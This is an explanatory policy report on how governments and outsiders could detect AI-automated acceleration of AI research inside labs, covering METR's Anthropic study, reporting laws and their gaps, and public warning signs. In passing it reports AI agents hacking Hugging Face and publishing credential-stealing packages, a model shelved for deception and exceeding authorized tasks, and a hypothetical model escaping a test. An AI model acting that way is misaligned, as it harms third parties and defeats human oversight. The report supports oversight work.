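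Even a reliable figure for staff productivity wouldn't show how much faster AI was improving, because estimates of how one affects the other differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement is partly about compute, because working faster helps researchers less if they have to wait for experiments.

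### METR's study of Anthropic

A better way is to measure the pace of progress directly and then ask what caused it. METR staff did this during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores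 may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. METR is very unsure of this split and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

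This is much better evidence of a software loop than a share of code, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This problem may be common, because explaining in detail how a lab sped up its research could help competitors do the same. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

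In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but readers could easily have thought that Anthropic was much further from a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

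Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development during the study. Anthropic now plans to give several outside organizations lasting access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If other labs did the same, outsiders could compare the labs without relying on each company's own definitions.

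### Which readings would point to a loop?

To show that a software loop has begun, a lab has to measure both automation and progress and account for changes in compute and staff, because no single indicator can show it.

| Automation | Pace of progress | Growth of compute and staff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | As before | AI does more work, but something else limits research |
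| Steady | Rising | As before | A new method, such as reasoning models in 2024 |
| Rising | Rising | Faster than before | Unclear, because extra chips or people could be responsible |
| Rising | Rising | As before | AI is probably speeding up research |
| Rising | Rising further with each generation of models | As before | The loop is probably feeding itself |

METR's results fit the fourth row best. AI at Anthropic seems to be helping build better AI, which then does more of the work, so a software loop has probably begun in a weak sense. The loop may not be able to sustain itself, because a one-time doubling could come from automating the easiest tasks. To find out, the lab would have to check whether each new generation of models raised the pace again while compute and staff grew on trend.

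Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and the AI systems that do research. Researchers could use these figures to better estimate r, the returns to research effort, and to see whether experiments are becoming a bottleneck.

Most of these indicators would be late because they measure automation that has already happened. METR published its results more than a year after October 2025, when the faster period in its data began. The indicators could also miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 98% of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. By Amdahl's law, research can go at most 50 times as fast as without AI. If AI takes over half of the remaining work, its share rises only from 98% to 99%, but the limit doubles to 100 times.

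## What must AI companies tell governments about their internal use of AI?

No law in California, New York or the EU requires AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, or how fast their unreleased models are improving. The laws there cover some internal use of AI, but mainly require reports on catastrophic risks and accidents.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly identical rules on internal use and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply.

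| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 calculations |
| Regular reports on internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | A high-level safety framework, with updates |
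| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework and a yearly overview of incidents | The company's safety framework | At most, summaries of the framework and model reports |

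*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) goes through these laws section by section. In both states, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses the catastrophic risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and the public gets a report on a particular model only when the company releases that model.

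The EU requires more detail, but not until a company places a model on the market. The company must then give the AI Office a report with evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities. For a model the company keeps internal, the AI Office mainly gets the framework, which describes the company's procedures rather than the model.

The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, may determine whether the auditors look at unreleased models.

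### Where internal use slips through

Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long the company uses the model, how many people use it, or how much they rely on the results. A lab could use a new model in its research for months and still call this testing.

It is also unclear how much internal use the EU rules cover. They apply to a general-purpose model once a company places it on the market, which a lab doesn't do if it keeps the model to itself. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and its preamble treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because labs connect them to tools and infrastructure before using them. They also think the exemption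 for scientific research shouldn't extend to work on commercial models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* treats the question as less certain. Even on the broader reading, a lab might avoid the rules by using the model only outside the EU.

Quarterly reports are also poorly suited to internal models, which can change every day rather than in distinct steps. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it could treat each one as minor. The gap between reports would matter most late in a software explosion. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the last three of nine doublings in software quality would take about two months, so an eightfold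 improvement could happen between two reports.

When a company does send a summary, California has little to check it against. Companies don't have to include their evaluation data, and they report only the assessments they chose to make. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by studying its internal risks less thoroughly. Customers and independent researchers can test a released model and contradict the company's description of it, but they have no access to a model used only inside the company.

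Stronger powers to demand documents wouldn't be enough to solve this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper also examined, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's registration rule helps a little because it requires large developers to identify themselves and renew their registration every two years, but they don't have to list their internal models.

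The compute thresholds could fail too, because SB 53 doesn't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, however capable it is. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, an equally capable model to one that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about a ninth as many in two years. A software loop would make the threshold outdated even sooner.

### A stronger model that stays in the lab for six months

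Suppose a lab with offices in California and New York and customers in Europe finishes training a model on February 1, 2027. The model's training compute is above all the thresholds, and it is much better at AI research than any model on sale. The lab uses it only for its own research, with no accidents, until releasing it on August 1.

| Duty | Who might learn of the model | When |
|---|---|---|
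| EU notice that a model has passed the compute threshold | European Commission | Possibly before February, if the rules apply before release |
| Quarterly risk summaries | California and New York | About the end of March, if the lab mentions the model |
| Detailed EU model report | AI Office | August |
| Public transparency report | Everyone | August |
| Safety framework and New York registration | Nobody, because neither has to name the model | Never |
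| Incident reports | Nobody, because there was no incident | Never |

The EU notice could come first, because a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. Some legal scholars think that a model intended for the EU market has to comply from the start of its development, though the Commission can't enforce this before release. But the threshold is so low that the Commission would learn only that the company had trained another large model, not whether the model was unusually good at research.

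The quarterly summaries are the more reliable source, but they would arrive about two months after the lab began using the model. By then the model could already have helped design its successor. The summaries cover catastrophic risk, so the lab could truthfully report a low risk without mentioning that its research had sped up. If the lab maintained that it was still testing the model, it might have no assessment to summarize.

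Even a useful summary might not reach the federal officials responsible for national security. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 lets California's emergency office share incident reports with the federal government, but doesn't authorize it to share the summaries of internal use.

An auditor hired under the White House accord might find the model earlier. The lab would have had an auditor since December, and the standards for internal controls would be one day old. But the accord's announced deadlines cover only hiring auditors and setting standards, and there is none for telling the government about unreleased models.

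Nothing in this example guarantees that the public would hear about the model before August.

### Would an accident reveal it?

Suppose that in May the model escapes from a test and hacks another company, without hurting anyone. The lab might still not have to tell California. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. A lab has to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, and the category for catastrophic harm starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which the lab would have to judge for itself.

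The EU might learn about a company's internal use of AI, judging by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, although the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it didn't intend to release. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the clearest reason for a duty to report was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part. If only the internal model had been involved, it would have been much less clear that OpenAI had a legal duty to report.

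The Act's definition of a serious incident also fits hacking badly. It covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to the environment or to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

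A lab may disclose a serious incident voluntarily, or because a released model happened to be involved. If an internal model speeds up research without causing trouble, the lab has even less to report.

### What could governments ask for instead?

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors. The reports would include measures of automation and progress, and would explain how a company decides to give its internal AI more work.

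The Institute for Law & AI proposes changes to SB 53 that would fit this approach. Quarterly risk reports would replace the summaries of internal use and would also cover automated AI research. A company would have to say whether a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose well above the level last reported, the company would have 24 hours to tell the state, though the company would still decide whether the risk had risen. In the example above, California might hear about the model in the first days of February instead of at the end of March.

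Other changes would reduce that discretion. Companies would have to report events that anyone can recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, even if the events caused no harm. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training and those below the compute threshold. California could also demand records and testimony, and bring in outside experts to examine the systems.

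More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. It wants companies to publish information about the automation of their research, and Congress to pass rules on risk management, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would advise officials and companies. That is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest every hour in 2026. CAISI needs the money because confidential reports are of little use without staff who can interpret them.

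### Auditors and resident supervisors

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside experts to evaluate a powerful model, and so check the company's claims, before the company uses it internally. In the example, an evaluator would have seen the model before February 1. This is the only remedy so far that would reliably give a warning before the model started work on its successor.

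An evaluation can become outdated as the model changes, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors or supervisors inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has inspectors working at nuclear plants, and Kwon and Casper note that they have real-time access to monitoring data. A resident supervisor at an AI lab could notice that researchers had moved chips from customers to experiments, or that a "test" had become everyday work. Outsiders can learn a lot this way, as METR did in its 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic invited METR and controlled what it could publish. A legal right of access would also apply to companies that don't want to let outsiders in.

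California has taken some steps in this direction. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that independently assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop further rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

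The resulting proposals go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have to disclose more about automated AI research, and the state could limit the use of AI to build its successors. None of this is law yet. According to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026), Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he planned an executive order for the following week. The order would let agencies begin preparing before the bills pass. Much now depends on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put independent verification and full incident reporting into law.

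Employees could fill some of the gaps in formal reporting. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. But its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that research is accelerating may not qualify. New York's law has no equivalent protection. Broader protections would help, but employees would still have to recognize the problem and be willing to risk their careers.

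### Cost, secrecy and abuse of power

Reporting takes time, and a broad rule could burden ordinary research. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest requirements for companies with the most capable systems, or for those whose systems pass some threshold. Those companies have the resources to report and already collect much of the data. Evaluation before internal use would burden them more. If it took a month, they would start using each new model a month later, while competitors in other countries might not have to wait. IFP wants near-term policies to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, which is easier with reports than with a compulsory delay.

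Companies also have legitimate secrets, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. Confidential reports to government are a reasonable compromise, and officials could publish anonymized findings from them. The public would have to trust the officials who had seen the evidence, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

Confidential files can leak, and a collection of reports on every leading lab would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The risk grows if California, New York, the US federal government and the EU all keep copies. Governments could reduce it by asking for less sensitive information, such as the share of a lab's work that AI does, which would help a rival much less than a description of the method that made this possible. Auditors could also study the most sensitive records inside the lab and take away only their conclusions. A dishonest auditor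 could still leak secrets, but labs already run that risk with their own employees.

The objection that governments might abuse their power is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except a favorite. In a dispute of this kind, the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

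Governments could reduce this danger by separating the power to collect information from the power to stop research. An office that can only read reports has less leverage over a company than one that can also shut down its models. The California proposals would give the state both powers, so they need stronger safeguards than a law that only required reporting. Independent auditors could also keep some of the information from politicians. But auditors who depend on the company for future work may be reluctant to report bad news, so governments would need strict rules on who chooses and pays them.

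## What evidence of hidden software progress reaches the public anyway?

Apart from the automation figures that some companies release, outsiders sometimes learn about software progress when a lab publishes internal records, usually long after the event. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding four years. The public therefore learned of the change nine months late. It must have begun even earlier inside OpenAI, because the analysis dates each model by its release.

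The change may have had little to do with AI doing research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the change fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. If gw is right, attentive outsiders could have guessed in the spring that something had improved, but they couldn't have known by how much.

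Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke with its trend, while two indexes that combine many public test results did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss can also miss gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

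A secretive lab can keep its loss figures private. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own curve in response to OpenAI's, but noted that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

### Tests of released models

METR's time horizon is the best-known public measure of what AI agents can do. METR works out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

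From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Such a large drop in the doubling time gave outsiders good reason to suspect that something had changed inside the labs.

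But the measure works only while the best models still fail at enough tasks. After METR expanded its test in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Five weeks later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) described the test as nearly saturated. The time-horizon estimates became much less precise as the horizons grew.

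| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

At 3.6 months per doubling, a twelvefold range covers about 13 months of progress, so the test could show that Opus 4.6 was very capable, but not whether it was ahead of or behind the trend.

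Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The best public models can already complete tasks nearly that long.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

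Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't add equal difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that were improving steadily would have seemed to improve faster as they passed through the easier range.

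It is also unclear how much these results reveal about AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three public measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and labs have trained their models hardest. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is part of the software loop, so models' weak judgment could slow the loop even while their time horizons kept rising.

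*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a fair warning against reading a horizon as the length of a real project. But Naam is criticizing extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and a test that exaggerates how useful AI is can still correctly show that AI is improving faster.

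All of these results arrive late. METR's regular updates cover public models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a measurement may come some time after a model's release or not at all. The delay before release can be longer. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the company didn't put a model of the same class on general sale until June, so outsiders waited at least three months. At the current pace, a lab's newest model would have more than three times the time horizon of one it had finished six months earlier.

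A secretive lab could keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one. Outsiders would see normal progress.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Prices could reveal improvements in efficiency that test scores miss. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

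Part of this fall came from hardware. Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 a year for everything else.

Even that overstates software's contribution, because newer chips also run AI agents better than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Correcting for this as well would leave software with a factor of about five, but that is only a rough guide because the figures cover different periods.

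Profit margins account for some of the rest. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Companies can also sell at a loss to win customers, which makes their software look more efficient than it is.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove these effects by looking at open models, which many firms can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. It then divides the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. Overall prices fell five- to tenfold a year in its data, but algorithms accounted for only about threefold. This is probably the best available estimate of the software part, and it matches the threefold yearly gain that other researchers have found in training efficiency.

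An acceleration would be hard to spot in such data. If algorithms began to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changed, prices would fall 56% each quarter instead of 47%. That change is about as large as the existing difference between subjects, since prices already fall 50–52% a quarter on mathematics benchmarks and 39–43% on games. Analysts would probably need several quarters of data to be sure, on top of the delay before a company sells the more efficient model.

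A company can also hide its gains by keeping its prices the same. If it cut the cost of running a model by 90%, its customers wouldn't notice, and it could use the savings to run ten times as many AI researchers.

### Results from models that nobody else can use

A lab can publish an unreleased model's results without giving anyone access to the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by such a model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day had a sign error. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, based on the number of attempts given in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In November, the Xena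 Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

The proof is unusually good evidence because anyone can check it without trusting the company or testing the model. It shows that OpenAI had a model this capable by October 6, but not when the model first reached that level, which could have been days or months earlier. It also doesn't show how much compute the model used or whether the model is equally good at AI research.

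Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 although it had no plans to sell the model to the public. It gave access to just over 40 organizations so that they could find and fix security flaws before others exploited them. No regulator forced it to do so, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes, and another company might have said nothing.

Labs have good reasons to publish discoveries in fields such as mathematics, which impress customers, investors and potential employees. They have much less reason to publish a better training method, since competitors could copy it. The discoveries that drive a software loop will therefore tend to stay inside the labs. A lab that hid its progress entirely would lose only some publicity.

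### Resignations, leaks and accidents

Employees can disclose information that their company withholds. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken".

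Such warnings deserve attention because they come from people who have worked inside a lab, but they are poor evidence of an acceleration. Nobody can work out a rate of progress from a general warning about extinction, and people may resign over safety even when research is moving at its usual speed. When they resign is also unpredictable, since some employees leave as soon as they become worried and others stay for years hoping to change the company.

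A leak can be more specific. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Outsiders learned of these problems before the planned release, much sooner than they could have by testing the model. But the report gave little indication of whether OpenAI had built the model faster than earlier ones.

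Accidents can also expose internal activity. The Hugging Face incident that Chan and colleagues describe made OpenAI's internal use of AI agents public. An accident is most likely to come out if it affects someone outside the lab, who can then publish an account. Epoch AI did this on November 13, 2026, only a few weeks after agents in another organization's evaluation probed its website in October. If an accident affects only the lab's own machines, outsiders may never hear of it.

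A secretive lab could limit leaks by telling fewer people about its most advanced work, enforcing confidentiality agreements and keeping its agents off the internet. This would be hard today because thousands of people work at the leading companies and many of them use the newest models. Automation could make it easier by letting a small group run most of the research with AI, so that fewer people would know enough to leak anything useful.

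### Would customers notice a shift to research?

If an AI company moved compute from customers to research, the change might show up in usage limits, speed or prices, but there seems to be no public case of outsiders detecting a shift this way. Limits also tighten when a new model is popular or a data center opens late, so even a sudden change would be ambiguous.

Spending estimates don't separate the two uses. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, and finds that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year.

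A growing lab can increase its research compute without taking any from customers. Suppose its total compute quadruples each year, in line with Anthropic's spending, and half of it serves customers. If the lab kept the amount serving customers constant for three months and gave every new chip to research, research compute would rise by about 83%. More efficient models might even let the lab serve additional customers with the chips already serving customers.

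Outsiders could detect a lab shifting compute from customers to internal use only by comparing the growth of its compute with the growth of customer use. They would need regular figures on both and would have to correct for efficiency improvements. Even then, they would find out only after the shift had happened. A lab could prevent the comparison by no longer reporting customer use.

### DeepSeek's surprise and the missing fission papers

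Public evidence is of little use if nobody understands it in time. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. DeepSeek gave much of the credit to better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised.

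DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published a detailed report on the underlying model, which estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Outsiders therefore had one or two months of warning, but most did not see what was coming.

AI Frontiers concludes that governments should track algorithms and data as well as chips and data centers. That is sensible, but DeepSeek made such tracking unusually easy by publishing its methods and letting anyone download its models. If a secretive lab had made the same improvements, outsiders might have seen only its chips, which would not have suggested a breakthrough.

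Secrecy can also be a clue. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched foreign physics journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 report that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. He found none, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. Flerov inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin (David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994).

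American physicists had begun to withhold papers in 1940, so Flerov noticed up to two years late. But he still wrote his letter before the United States had built its giant uranium and plutonium plants, and more than three years before the first nuclear test. In this case, outsiders could notice the missing papers before there was much construction to see. The missing papers couldn't show how far the Americans had got, though, and Stalin's government didn't have to rely on them, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb in 1941.

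The inference worked because fission had been an open and very active field, so its sudden silence was strange. AI labs already keep much of their work secret. The average score on a transparency index for AI developers fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 within a year, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Axios. A lab that publishes little can start a secret project without any visible change.

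Regular disclosures would make it easier to notice when a company stops publishing. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept updating the loss curves they published in late 2026, and one of them suddenly stopped, outsiders would have reason to ask why. The company might be hiding a breakthrough, but it might also have fallen behind its competitor.

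## How much warning would each route give, and when would governments need to act?

A warning sign helps only if governments can confirm it and respond before the dangerous capability arrives. Usable warning is the time left between the completion of their response and the capability's arrival, and it is negative if the response comes too late.

### Data centers, fabs and the software loop

Suppose officials need three months to confirm a sign and 18 months to pass a law and put it into effect. Eighteen months isn't especially slow. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after it was enacted in December 2025. The table's last column shows a government that already has the powers it needs and can use them within a month.

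| Route | First sign to dangerous capability | Usable warning, 18-month response | Usable warning, one-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data center | 31 months | 10 months | 27 months |
| Data center in an existing factory | 7 months | −14 months | 3 months |
| New fab | 60 months | 39 months | 56 months |
| Software loop, government with internal reports | 17 months | −4 months | 13 months |
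| Software loop, public evidence only | 11 months | −10 months | 7 months |

The figures for the buildout assume that the dangerous model can't exist without the new hardware, and that training it takes three months, as it does for leading models today. Most of the other inputs come from real projects. Google's first building in Omaha opened about 28 months after builders cleared the land, and xAI converted its Memphis factory in 122 days. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 54 months from announcement to volume production, and the table adds an assumed three months for installing the chips.

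The 17 months for the software loop come from Chan and colleagues, who calculated how long AI progress would take to become ten times faster after full automation. The table assumes that the dangerous capability arrives when progress reaches that speed, that a government with internal reports learns of full automation immediately, and that the public finds out six months later. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview at least three months before the company sold a comparable model, so a six-month delay is plausible for a lab that is in no hurry to release.

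The time available depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If the returns to research were weak enough for the tenfold pace to take 32 months, even the 18-month response would finish in time, with 11 months to spare for the government and five for the public. But a dangerous capability could also emerge earlier, perhaps after three doublings of software quality. That point would come about ten and a half months in, when progress would be a little more than twice as fast as today. Officials who relied on public evidence would then have about two weeks to spare, even with a one-month response.

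Governments could also treat today's partial automation of AI research as the first warning sign, rather than waiting for full automation. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of the research tasks by 2032. Counting from partial automation would therefore add between one and about five years of warning. But governments would have to act on much weaker evidence, because partial automation may never lead to an explosion.

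### What a delay costs

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold during an 18-month legislative process. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours by this measure. If a legislature started work on a bill today, the figure would be about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the time the law took effect.

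| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
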